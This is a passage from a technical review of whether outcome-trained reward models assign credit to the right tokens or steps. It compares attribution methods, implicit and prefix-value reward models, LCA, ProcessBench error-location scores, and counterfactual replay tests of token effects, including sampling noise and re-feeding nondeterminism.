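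A reward model can have this problem even if it ranks whole responses accurately. If polite answers are correct more often, a model that rewards "Certainly" will rank answers better than chance, but the word doesn't make 112 correct. *RREDCoT* (2026) reached a related conclusion about reasoning models. It compared standard attribution methods with credit estimated from sampled continuations and found that the two captured different things. It argues that attribution that ignores the correct solution will inevitably pick up features unrelated to reaching it.

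Nguyen discusses a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing on some well-defined tasks, including finding features that a model should not be using. The properties that make Shapley values look principled, such as adding up to the whole, therefore don't guarantee useful answers, even for some kinds of audit, though the proof doesn't show that the methods always fail.

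### The proponents' reply

The usual defence of token rewards is that they only have to help the policy learn, not grade each token correctly, and that dividing a reward in the wrong place can't change which policy is best. Chan and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, Koo and colleagues, and Li and colleagues (for RED) all appeal to potential-based shaping for this guarantee. The standard theorem doesn't directly apply to Chan and colleagues' potential, which depends on the finished response and not only on the prefix. The guarantee still holds because the total reward of every response stays the same.

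As with RED earlier, this guarantee isn't evidence that the token scores are good. It also doesn't cover P2T, whose token rewards change the total. Wu and colleagues instead defend P2T's scores on the grounds that they come from a model trained to judge whether steps are correct. This is a reasonable argument for the step rewards, but it doesn't show that P2T divides them correctly among the tokens within a step. Also, changing only the process reward model moved P2T's accuracy from 50.0% to 53.8%.

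Proponents can also point to faster training. On the film reviews, ABC reached ordinary training's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. But Chan and colleagues also tested dividing the reward equally among all tokens. On dialogue, the average reward during training was 5.78 with the ordinary reward, 6.44 with the equal split and 6.55 with ABC, so most of the gain came from spreading the reward out, which requires no information about the tokens. On film reviews, the equal split did worse than the ordinary reward (6.60 compared with 7.21) and ABC did better (8.32), so the attention weights may have helped there.

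Cao and colleagues used the same code for these two tasks and got the opposite pattern for the equal split. In their tests after training, the equal split scored higher than the ordinary reward on film reviews (7.73 against 6.86) and lower on dialogue (6.17 against 6.93). SCAR had the highest reward on both, at 9.27 and 7.31.

Other comparisons give conflicting results about which attribution method is best. Li and colleagues found that ABC did worse than ordinary PPO at question answering. In Koo and colleagues' experiments on helpful dialogue, ABC produced a higher average reward than Shapley values (6.24 against 5.91), but a language model judge chose the Shapley-trained policy's answers more often. On a second dataset, the judge chose the ABC-trained policy's answers more often, and the Shapley-trained policy did worse than one trained on the ordinary reward.

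## Do the scores agree with the errors that people mark?

A better policy is only indirect evidence that low scores fall on real mistakes. Comparing the scores with mistakes that people have marked is a more direct test. For maths, the usual benchmark is ProcessBench, in which experts marked the first error in each flawed solution. Language models wrote its 3,400 solutions: 400 for grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which get harder in that order.

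A scorer has to name the exact step. Let $a_e$ be the share of flawed solutions in which it picks the experts' step, and $a_c$ the share of correct solutions in which it flags nothing. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e+a_c}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, so it stays close to the lower one. A scorer that finds 11.3% of first errors and finds no error in 84.6% of correct solutions gets an F1 of 19.9. If every solution had seven steps and the errors were spread evenly, the best random guesser would still score about 15.

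### From token scores to a verdict on each step

Nikulkov tried three rules for converting the scores into the yes or no that ProcessBench requires for each step. One flags a step if the model's output falls by more than a set amount between the end of the previous step and the end of this one. The other two use the sigmoid function to turn both outputs into numbers between 0 and 1, then use either the difference or the ratio of those numbers.

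Applying the sigmoid before measuring how far the output falls can change which step looks worse. Suppose the output falls from 6 to 3 during one step and from 1 to −1 during another. The raw falls are 3 and 2, so the first step looks worse. After the sigmoid, the falls are about 0.05 and 0.46, so the second looks much worse.

For each outcome-trained model, Nikulkov chose the rule and threshold that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K, then applied them to all four sets. The models never train on step labels, but Nikulkov used step labels to choose the rule and threshold that determine their verdicts, and GSM8K counts for a quarter of the average. The rules use only the outputs at the ends of steps, so ProcessBench tests step scores, not token scores.

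### How outcome-trained models do

All the 8-billion-parameter models in this table started from Llama 3.1 8B. The ones trained on maths all used the same problems, with labels based only on final answers.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-labelled, 72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| TCRM, 8B | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
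| Implicit reward (DPO), 8B | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Implicit reward (cross-entropy), 8B | 67.6 | 46.2 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 42.8 |
| Implicit reward (DPO) without the reference model, 8B | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| Attention-based credit, 8B | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 |
| TCRM trained on general preferences, 8B | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 |

The 72B model is nine times as large as the others, started from a model specialised in maths and learned from different data, so the 33-point gap doesn't measure the value of step labels alone. Size probably isn't the main reason for the gap, since a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scores 73.5. Another model of that size, trained on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, scores 56.5. Step labels don't guarantee a good result, since two 8-billion-parameter models trained on them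 score only 28.4 and 26.6 in Nikulkov's full comparison.

TCRM has the highest average of the outcome-trained models, but its lead is small and depends on GSM8K, the tuned set. Without GSM8K, TCRM averages 36.9, the DPO model 33.6, and the DPO model without its reference 37.8. Dropping the reference barely changes the DPO model's overall average, but it lowers F1 by 14 points on GSM8K and raises it by 10 on Omni-MATH.

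Nikulkov ran the attention-based method on the maths-trained TCRM model itself, so the gap between the two results doesn't come from using different models. The network scores 44.9 when the token scores are taken from its outputs and 24.7 when they are taken from its attention weights. On the two hardest sets, the attention scores are hardly better than guessing.

The last row supports the earlier doubts about midpoint accuracy. The Llama version of TCRM trained on general preferences was good at predicting the preferred response from its first half, but TCRM trained on the same kind of data is poor at finding errors in maths.

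### Training every prefix on the final outcome

Gao and colleagues blame the implicit models' weak results on training only the total for the finished response. Their remedy, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), averages the log-ratios up to token $k$,

$$\bar v_k=\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

and trains this average at every prefix to predict whether the final answer is correct ($c=1$) or not ($c=0$):

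$$L=-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[c\log\sigma(\bar v_k-m)+(1-c)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_k+m)\big)\Big].$$

The margin $m$, normally 5, encourages averages above 5 in correct solutions and below −5 in failed ones. Apart from this margin, the target is the same one Cobbe and colleagues used for their verifier.

This loss restricts how a model can divide its score between the tokens in the earlier two-token example. If AA is correct and BB is not, the loss penalizes a model that puts its whole score on the second token, because that model's score after the first A is zero. But, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, a prefix containing an error still gets a positive label if the solution later recovers.

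The table compares IPVRM with several other models, including Q-RM, the token-level method of Chen and colleagues. The ranking columns give each reward model's average accuracy when it picks one solution out of 4, 16 or 64, on two sets of maths problems.

| Base model | F1: implicit | F1: Q-RM | F1: IPVRM | Ranking: implicit | Ranking: Q-RM | Ranking: IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.1 |
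| Qwen3 8B | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

IPVRM raises F1 by 13.7 points and ranking accuracy by 3.0 on the smallest Qwen model, but by 3.4 and 0.1 on the 8B model. The margin accounts for only about two points of the F1 gain on the small model, where F1 is still 37.0 without it. The rest could come from the prefix training, dividing by length or a much larger $\beta$ (10 instead of 0.05), and Gao and colleagues don't separate these effects.

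Q-RM makes their explanation less convincing. Its loss compares the average token score of one whole response with that of another, so it never trains on separate prefixes. Unlike the implicit models, it scores each token with the raw output of a separate network instead of a log-ratio. Q-RM still comes within a point of IPVRM on three of the four base models, so training on whole responses can't be the only cause of the implicit models' low F1.

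The ranking and F1 columns are based on different solutions as well as different tasks. The solutions for ranking came from the same policy as the training data, which writes in labelled stages such as "assess", "advance" and "verify". Gao and colleagues point out that ProcessBench solutions have a different format, so the unfamiliar text may explain some of the implicit models' trouble there.

There is better evidence that ranking solutions and finding errors are separate skills. Gadetsky and colleagues had several reward models choose among eight solutions from the same policy for each problem in three maths sets. Every reward model had an average accuracy between 60.0% and 60.8%, while a perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%. Two of the models, with accuracies of 60.0% and 60.6%, have F1 scores for finding errors of 26.6 and 73.5 respectively in Nikulkov's comparison.

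Gao and colleagues also found that a change in training can improve one of the two skills while worsening the other. On the small Qwen model, giving more weight to late prefixes raised ranking accuracy on MATH problems from 45.2% to 46.5% but lowered F1 from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving more weight to early prefixes lowered ranking accuracy to 43.1% and raised F1 to 40.1. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, although some of the differences were tiny.

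### Scoring the step or the whole prefix

Two natural rules for judging a step use log-ratios. The step rule adds up the scores in that step alone, and the prefix rule adds up all the scores from the start of the response through that step. Suppose three steps have totals of +3, +2 and −1.5, and each rule flags sums below zero. The step rule flags the last step, but the prefix rule misses the error because the first two steps keep the running total at +3.5.

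Yuan and colleagues' evaluation code used the prefix rule. Gao and colleagues used the step rule for their main results and reported both for the small Qwen model:

| Model | Average F1, whole prefix | Average F1, step only |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Implicit reward (cross-entropy) | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| IPVRM | 32.1 | 39.1 |

IPVRM is ahead under both rules, and its lead over the cross-entropy model grows from 8.3 points to 13.7 with the step rule. This counts slightly against the argument that training should match use, because IPVRM's loss trains an average over the whole prefix, while its best results come from a sum over one step, which the loss never scores directly.

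Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The cross-entropy version of the implicit reward scores 42.8 in Nikulkov's table and from 25.4 to 42.2 in Gao and colleagues' table, depending on the base model. Jia and colleagues trained it on a 7-billion-parameter maths model and got 32.5.

### The weakest link

Jia and colleagues argue that adding up step scores is the wrong way to connect steps to outcomes, because a single incorrect step makes a solution incorrect. Their method, *learnable credit assignment* (LCA), builds this rule into training.

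The problem resembles *multiple-instance learning*, in which labels apply to bags of items and a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. For example, a label might indicate that a microscope slide contains an abnormality, but not where. In LCA, the bag is the solution, the items are its prefixes, and a prefix is positive if it contains an error.

The obvious way to apply the rule is *max-pooling*, which takes the largest error probability among the prefixes as the prediction for the whole solution. When Jia and colleagues tried it, F1 on the MATH set rose at first and then collapsed. The model predicted almost no chance of an error until the last step, where the prediction jumped. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the model could fit the label from that prefix alone and output zero everywhere else, which made it an ordinary outcome reward model.

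LCA uses a weighted average instead. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability that the prefix ending at step $t$ contains an error, the prediction for the solution is

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Prefixes with high error probabilities get more weight, but every prefix gets some. The weighted average behaves like the maximum when $\alpha$ is small and like a plain average when $\alpha$ is large. For example, a failed four-step solution whose first error is in step 2 has a label of 1, so a prediction below 1 increases the loss.

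| Error probabilities after each step | Maximum | LCA, α = 1 | LCA, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (flags only the end) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (flags everything) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With $\alpha$ at 1, flagging only the end fits this solution poorly, and flagging everything fits it best. The rest of the data should prevent this, because some correct solutions begin with the same sound reasoning and push those early probabilities down.

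Jia and colleagues prove that the true prefix labels uniquely minimize the expected loss if $\alpha$ is small enough. The proof assumes that sound prefixes don't occur too much more often in failed solutions than in correct ones. This assumption fails if the policy never solves a problem, because the sound prefixes of its attempts then occur only in failed solutions. The proof also needs solution labels that record whether the reasoning contains an error, which a final answer doesn't always reveal.

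### LCA's results

For the main experiments, Jia and colleagues took 445,000 maths solutions and kept only the correctness of their final answers. They chose $\alpha=1$ because it gave the best F1 on ProcessBench's MATH set. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LCA averaged 37.6 across the four sets, and the next best method, the implicit reward, averaged 30.9. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, LCA averaged 40.2.

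On the Qwen model, LCA's average was only slightly higher than PQM's 38.1. PQM learns to rank steps and needs an estimate of where the first error is. Without the MATH set, the averages are 37.3 and 36.2, and PQM is better on both of the hardest sets. The Llama result is firmer, since LCA still leads by about six points without MATH.

With the Qwen model, LCA was much worse at locating errors on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. On GSM8K, it picked the step that experts had marked in 51.2% of flawed solutions and found no error in 91.7% of correct ones. On Omni-MATH, those figures were 11.3% and 84.6%.

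LCA did far better in another experiment. Jia and colleagues took solutions with human step labels and replaced those labels with one label per solution, marking whether it contained any error. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on these labels averaged 64.3, close to the score of the same model trained on every step label. This suggests that labels on whole solutions can locate errors quite well under good conditions, although Jia and colleagues picked the best $\alpha$ using ProcessBench results.

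The different base model and training solutions probably account for much of the gap between 40.2 and 64.3, but no experiment separates them. Unreliable final-answer labels are a less likely explanation. In another experiment, they replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with flawed ones that were still labeled "correct", and F1 fell only to 62.0.

The approach also worked outside maths, on a dataset of reasoning in 14 subjects that include law, physics and health. LCA had an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a model trained on every step label. Again, the whole-solution labels came from step annotations rather than final answers. Both models wrongly flagged errors in about two-thirds of the correct solutions.

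### What a model can find with no labels

A language model may already be able to recognise errors before it is trained on outcome labels, so a good F1 doesn't prove that the labels taught it where errors are.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a process reward model, uPRM, with no correctness labels on steps or answers. They put a plus sign after each step that they provisionally treated as correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then read the probabilities that a language model gave to these signs. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are those probabilities after step $t$, the case for step $j$ being the first error is

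$$S_j=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+.$$

The language model scores several solutions together, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. uPRM then learns to choose error positions with high joint scores. Because uPRM can get a very high joint score just by choosing the same error position for every solution, Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction.

With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, uPRM's F1 scores were 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four sets, an average of 48.4. The same base model averaged 37.2 when it judged each solution separately without the extra training. uPRM was trained without labels, yet it did better than every outcome-trained model in Nikulkov's table. It was also larger than those models and had a different base, so the comparison doesn't show that outcome labels are useless.

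Other evidence suggests that outcome labels do help. The Qwen maths model that reached 40.2 with LCA averages only 19.9 when prompted to find errors. But prompting may understate the model's ability to recognise them.

Gao and colleagues' experiments included a more useful control, EndoRM, which reads token rewards from a language model trained to imitate solutions but given no reward training. Its average F1 is about 30 on every base model except one, where it is 28.8. EndoRM beats the trained implicit reward on the two smallest models (30.6 against 25.4, and 30.2 against 27.9), but the implicit reward is well ahead on the 8B model, at 42.2 against 30.8. Outcome training therefore seems to add information about errors in the 8B model, but in the two smallest it left the scores worse than EndoRM's.

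### Tokens and error spans in translation

Translation is a better place to test single tokens, because a mistake is often one word. In *MT-RewardTree*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025) built a test from pairs of possible next tokens for the same unfinished translation. It has 200 pairs for each of six directions between English and German, Chinese or Russian. The reward model is correct on a pair if it gives the better token the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

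The labels, however, came from an automatic quality metric, COMETKiwi, rather than from people. Feng and colleagues took a translation model's two most likely next tokens and had the model finish the translation three times from each. They labeled the token with the higher average COMETKiwi score as correct. The test therefore measures agreement with an estimate of which token leads that model to better translations, as judged by COMETKiwi. With three continuations per token, some of the labels are probably wrong.

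A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO on ordinary pairs of translations picked the better token 57.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 66.0% when the training pairs shared a prefix and diverged at a single token. The training labels in both cases apply to whole translations, so the gain fits the earlier argument about data that vary the right tokens separately. Some of the gain may instead come from the training pairs' similarity to the test, since Feng and colleagues built both by the same procedure.

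The better of these models was much more accurate with complete translations, choosing the better one in 86.3% of the same test pairs. A version based on Llama chose the better translation 77.6% of the time but the better token only 57.8% of the time.

In translation research, professional annotators mark the stretch of text that contains each error, using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Feng and colleagues didn't use MQM data because it is expensive and doesn't compare alternative tokens. But the marked spans are well suited to checking whether low scores fall on mistakes.

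For a 2021 Eval4NLP workshop task, entrants had to explain a sentence-level quality score by scoring each word, and the organisers compared these word scores with errors that people had marked. In 2023, Rei and colleagues used attribution on translation metrics such as COMET in *The Inside Story*, and found that the metrics rely on token-level information that matches marked errors. These metrics learn from scores for whole sentences, much as outcome-trained reward models do. The evidence is encouraging for attribution in translation, but comparing a translation with its source is easier than judging an answer to an open question, as a reward model may have to do.

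None of these studies compares token scores with human marks in open-ended chat, or with spans that people have marked as hallucinated. People have marked irrelevant and incorrect passages in QA-Feedback, a dataset of long answers to questions, so a comparison is possible for at least one related task. Chen and colleagues trained Q-RM on the dataset's preferences between whole answers, but they evaluated it by training policies with it and scoring the policies' answers with other reward models. Comparing Q-RM's token scores with the marked passages would test the scores more directly.

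### Disagreement about where an error is

Human marks are an imperfect standard. ProcessBench leaves out the solutions its experts disagreed on most, so its F1 scores cover only the clearer cases. Even in these, a scorer gets no credit for picking a different step from the official label, even if one of the experts chose that step. It also gets no credit for being one step late, although a person checking the solution would probably find the warning useful.

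People can also disagree about where an error span begins and ends. If a translation describes a "red car" as a "blue lorry", one annotator might mark the two wrong words separately and another might mark the whole phrase. A scorer that penalises only "lorry" matches one of the first annotator's two marks and part of the second annotator's single mark.

A deeper problem is that an error may appear in the text some time after the faulty idea that caused it. Jia and colleagues show a ProcessBench solution to a problem about distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The task is to find their smallest possible sum:

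| Step | What the solution does | LCA's error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factorises 84 and decides to use as few numbers as possible | 18% |
| 2 | Takes out the 7 and factorises the remaining 12 as 2² × 3 | 3% |
| 3 | Proposes 7, 2, 2 and 3 | 84% |
| 4 | Adds them up to get 14 | 94% |

The experts marked step 3, because the integers have to be distinct and 2 appears twice. LCA agrees. But the advice in step 1 to use the fewest possible numbers is already bad, since that would mean 84 alone, which has a far larger sum. Step 2 then breaks 12 into the factors that produce the repeated 2. To stop the policy from repeating this mistake, someone might reasonably penalise the first two steps, but a score that did so would fail the test.

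The final answer also happens to be right, because 3, 4 and 7 are distinct, multiply to 84 and add to 14. A label based on the final answer would mark this solution as correct, and a perfect value function would end with a high score. LCA gives a 94% chance that the reasoning contains an error, even though it was trained only on final answers. This example is hand-picked, but it shows that a model trained on outcomes can sometimes detect an error that the final answer doesn't reveal.

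## Do the scores match what happens when a token or step is changed?

An expert can mark 17 × 6 = 112 as an error without knowing how often the policy would recover from it. To measure how much the error matters, researchers go back to that point, change the token and let the policy finish both versions many times. For the "112" in line 5 of the earlier arithmetic solution, this *counterfactual test* has four steps:

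1. Cut the solution just before "112", so that it ends in "17 × 6 =".
2. Make two copies. Add the original "112" to one and an alternative, such as "102", to the other.
3. Have the same policy finish each copy $N$ times, sampling at random as it normally would.
4. Check the final answers and subtract one success rate from the other.

If $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated effect of writing $a$ instead of $b$ is

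$$\hat e=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j^{(a)}-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j^{(b)}.$$

The true rates in the example are 0.05 and 0.90, so the estimated replacement effect should be close to −0.85. If nothing is added to the second copy and the policy generates the next token, the same comparison estimates the advantage instead.

Masking a token, as attribution methods do, leaves the later text in place, so the reward model's input still contains the 1,312 that followed from the 112. In a counterfactual test, the policy rewrites everything after the changed token. It must also generate new continuations from the original token, because the original ending is only one random result. Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time after a harmless token but happened to fail in this solution. Comparing that one failure with a 60% success rate for the alternative would make the token appear to cause a 60-point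 loss.

### How many continuations does the test need?

If the true success rates are $p_a$ and $p_b$, the standard error of the estimated effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{N}+\frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{N}}.$$

It is largest when both rates are near 0.5. The last column below gives the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant at the 95% level.

| Continuations per copy | Standard error of each rate | Standard error of the difference | Difference that stands out |
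|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The test would miss a true effect of exactly this size about half the time. The formula also understates the difference needed with four continuations per copy, where an exact test gives a significant result only if one copy succeeds all four times and the other never does. The effect of the 112 is so large that the test would usually detect it anyway. Detecting an effect of 0.10 takes nearly 200 continuations per copy.

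In their work on the reliability of process rewards, Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as a count, such as three successes in four attempts, rather than as a known success rate of 75%. The problem is worst early in a response, when the outcome is still open. According to *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026), getting even the sign of an early token's advantage right takes a prohibitive number of continuations.

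Most single tokens seem to have small effects. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared a small student model with a larger teacher model on ten maths problems that the teacher always solved and the student never solved in four attempts. In 40 failed student solutions, they found 5,901 places where the two models preferred different next tokens and a swap changed the text. At each place, they inserted one token from the teacher and had the student complete the solution. The student succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% when it continued from the same prefix with its own token. This is an average gain of 1.4 percentage points, on problems picked to make the teacher's advantage visible. Detecting an effect of that size at a single token would take more than 3,500 continuations from each version of the text. When the teacher wrote the next 128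 tokens instead of one, the gain was 16.5 points.

### Searching for tokens with large effects

A few tokens can matter a lot even when the average is small. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small Microsoft language model, describes *pivotal-token search*, an early way to find them. The search estimates the chance of success at the start and end of a stretch of text. If the two estimates differ by less than a threshold, it moves on. Otherwise it splits the stretch in two and repeats this on each part until it reaches single tokens.

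One illustration uses 529 continuations after every token and a threshold of 0.2, which is more than six standard errors. In a solution written by GPT-4o, the word "negative" made success likely, but a later token, "(a", put it at risk again. The model had given "(a" a probability of only 12%. According to the report, ordinary DPO with the whole solution as a preferred response would strongly reinforce this token because it was improbable, even though it lowered the chance of success.

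The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel. In the arithmetic example, line 1 lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.30 and line 2 restores it to 0.60. A search that starts with both lines together measures no change and stops. The tokens it does find often aren't mistakes. In one algebra problem, two ways of clearing the denominators were equally valid, but the model was more likely to succeed with one of them.

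In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested every token instead of splitting the text. They had seven models each attempt 230 maths problems once, then sampled 64 continuations after each token. This took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs, even though they stopped early on solutions that looked hopeless. They call a token a *cliff* if the success rate falls by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors, which is a fall of about 0.25 when the success rate is near 0.5.

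Testing so many tokens produces some false cliffs. If the true chance of success stayed at 0.5 for 1,000 tokens, sampling noise alone would create about three. Ko and colleagues therefore drew new continuations for the first cliff in each failed solution. On grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 60% of the time when it restarted just before the cliff and 23% when it restarted just after. The new continuations played no part in choosing the cliffs, so this gap is good evidence that the cliffs are real on average.

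Cliffs don't always fall on errors either. In one solution to a contest problem, the chance of success dropped sharply at two tokens, but neither was the arithmetic mistake, a wrong value of 443. The chance of success recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself. As in the arithmetic example, a perfect value function would fail a first-error test here. Between 38% and 82% of cliffs, depending on the model, were also the model's most probable token, so a low probability is an unreliable sign of a harmful token.

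### IPVRM's one-step signal

Unlike these searches, Gao and colleagues' experiment tested the scores of a reward model, IPVRM, which learns only from final answers. The researchers used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They cut each sampled solution at a random point, took the policy's five most likely next tokens, and had the policy complete the solution once from each. This gave 2,500 branches, each with a single right or wrong answer.

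The accumulated prefix value predicted the answers moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. (Gao and colleagues write this value with absolute-value bars, which would remove its sign if read literally.) The one-step signal, which is the change in the log-ratio sum caused by the candidate token, had a correlation of only 0.023 with the answers. Gao and colleagues conclude that this signal isn't a faithful estimate of the eventual result and describe it as a local training signal. They say a weak correlation is expected because one token rarely decides the outcome of a long solution.

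Even a perfect score would correlate only weakly with the results if each token has a small effect on the chance of success. The policy solves about a third of these problems, so a single result has a standard deviation of about 0.47. If candidate tokens typically change the chance of success by 0.05, a perfect score would have a correlation of about 0.05/0.47, or 0.11, with the results. The margin of error with 2,500 branches is about 0.04, or more if the five branches from one cut tend to have the same result. IPVRM's signal therefore falls well short of perfect if typical effects are 0.05. If they are nearer 0.02, a perfect score would have a correlation of about 0.04, and this check couldn't distinguish it from a useless one.

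A sharper comparison would use the same data but rank the five candidates from each cut only against each other. They share a problem and a prefix, so this would remove differences in difficulty between problems. The AUC of 0.64 doesn't control for those differences, and a model whose scores reflected only how easy each problem was could also get above 0.5.

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, suggest averaging the token scores in each solution and checking whether correct solutions get higher averages. This needs no replay and takes less compute. They tried it on scores that measure how extra information in the prompt changes a token's probability. On problems from a maths contest, the scores compared the token's probability given a helpful explanation with its probability given a plausible but incorrect one, and the AUC was 0.505. On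 biology questions, where the extra information was the correct answer, the AUC was between 0.813 and 0.924. These scores don't come from outcome-trained reward models, but the check would work on any token score.

A score can rank tokens correctly and still fail this check, so passing it is not a necessary condition for correct ranking, though they call it one. Suppose a score ranks the candidate tokens perfectly at every position. Adding 5 to every candidate's score wherever the policy is likely to fail leaves those rankings unchanged, but failed solutions then get higher averages than correct ones. The check is still a sensible first screen, since a score that fails it needs other evidence in its favour.

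### Two measurements of the same effects

Replay should give consistent results when repeated before we use it to judge a score. Zhang tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Zhang took four turns from each of 43 task attempts, 172 turns in all. At each turn, Zhang ran the original action and four alternatives, with 16 continuations per action, then repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations. As before, each effect is relative to the average of the four alternatives.

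The two sets of measurements had a Pearson correlation of 0.736 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.330. A few large effects can dominate the Pearson correlation, whereas the Spearman correlation uses only the effects' ranks, so each turn counts about equally. With one continuation per action in the first set, both correlations were 0.236, so adding continuations raised the Pearson correlation much more. This is probably because a few turns had large effects that both sets detected, while most had effects so small that noise determined their order. Even with 16 continuations per action, Zhang could distinguish only 3 of the 172 effects from zero.

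Ranking turns within the same attempt worked better. The two sets gave the same order for 103 of the 150 untied pairs. However, 108 of the 258 possible pairs were tied in at least one set, so this figure leaves out many of the hardest cases.

Zhang also compared two existing credit scores with replay. One is based on the probability the policy assigns to an action when given the attempt's outcome. Its median rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.019, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.081, showing no clear alignment. The other comes from a 72-billion-parameter language model that labels each action as good, neutral or bad. Its median was 0.114, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Neither is an outcome-trained reward model, so these results are more useful for showing how to run the test than for judging the scores in this report's earlier tables.

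That comparison used an older set of replays with only three continuations per action, which limits how high any score's correlation could be. If two 16-continuation measurements have a Pearson correlation of 0.736, each should have a correlation of about √0.736, or 0.86, with the true effects. Three-continuation measurements had a correlation of 0.436 with 16-continuation ones, so their correlation with the true effects is about 0.436/0.86, or 0.51. Even a perfect score would therefore reach only about 0.5, so a result of 0.114 shouldn't be compared with 1. This limit is a rough guide because Zhang's medians are rank correlations within attempts.

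In a second experiment, the score's apparent benefit depended heavily on the control. For 30 failed attempts, Zhang used the likelihood-based score to choose which of four turns to change, and a first set of replays to choose the new action. In a second set of replays, the new action raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over rerunning the original action at the same turn. But picking the turn at random and choosing the new action in the same way worked nearly as well. The score's advantage over random was 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Most of the gain may have come from trying several actions and keeping the best, which doesn't require a good score.

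### Re-feeding the text or resuming the model

Returning a model to an earlier point also may not restore its exact state. As a language model writes, the software stores intermediate results for every token so that later tokens can attend to them. Most replay studies don't keep these results, but recompute them by feeding the prefix back in as a new prompt. The recomputed results would be identical in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which the GPU adds them. That order can change with the other requests in the same batch. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the continuations diverge.

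Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on grade-school maths problems, at places where the model's two most likely tokens had similar probabilities. Matteson estimated each token's effect by resuming from the stored state, repeated the identical requests as a control (the *replica floor*), and then estimated the effect again by re-feeding the text. All three passes used the same random seeds. Two estimates disagree if exactly one of them is positive. Places where all the estimates were zero don't count.

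| Model and setting | Continuations per token | Identical repeat disagrees | Re-feeding disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, greedy | 1 | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, batch-invariant software | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Across six configurations, re-feeding produced 14 to 28 percentage points more disagreement than the floor, which was between 9% and 23%. The software in the last row, which always adds numbers in the same order, removed the problem completely. Matteson develops a tool for saving model states, but recommends this software, written by others, as the first choice.

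Replay is more reliable than these figures make it sound. Most disagreements were between zero and a small positive or negative effect, and re-feeding didn't raise or lower the estimates on average. The passes shared their random seeds, so perfect arithmetic would have made them identical, but ordinary replay studies don't rely on identical passes. If they repeated a measurement with new seeds, the estimates would differ anyway, by the amounts in the earlier table of standard errors. Re-feeding probably adds little to that error, although Matteson didn't run a pass with new seeds to compare.

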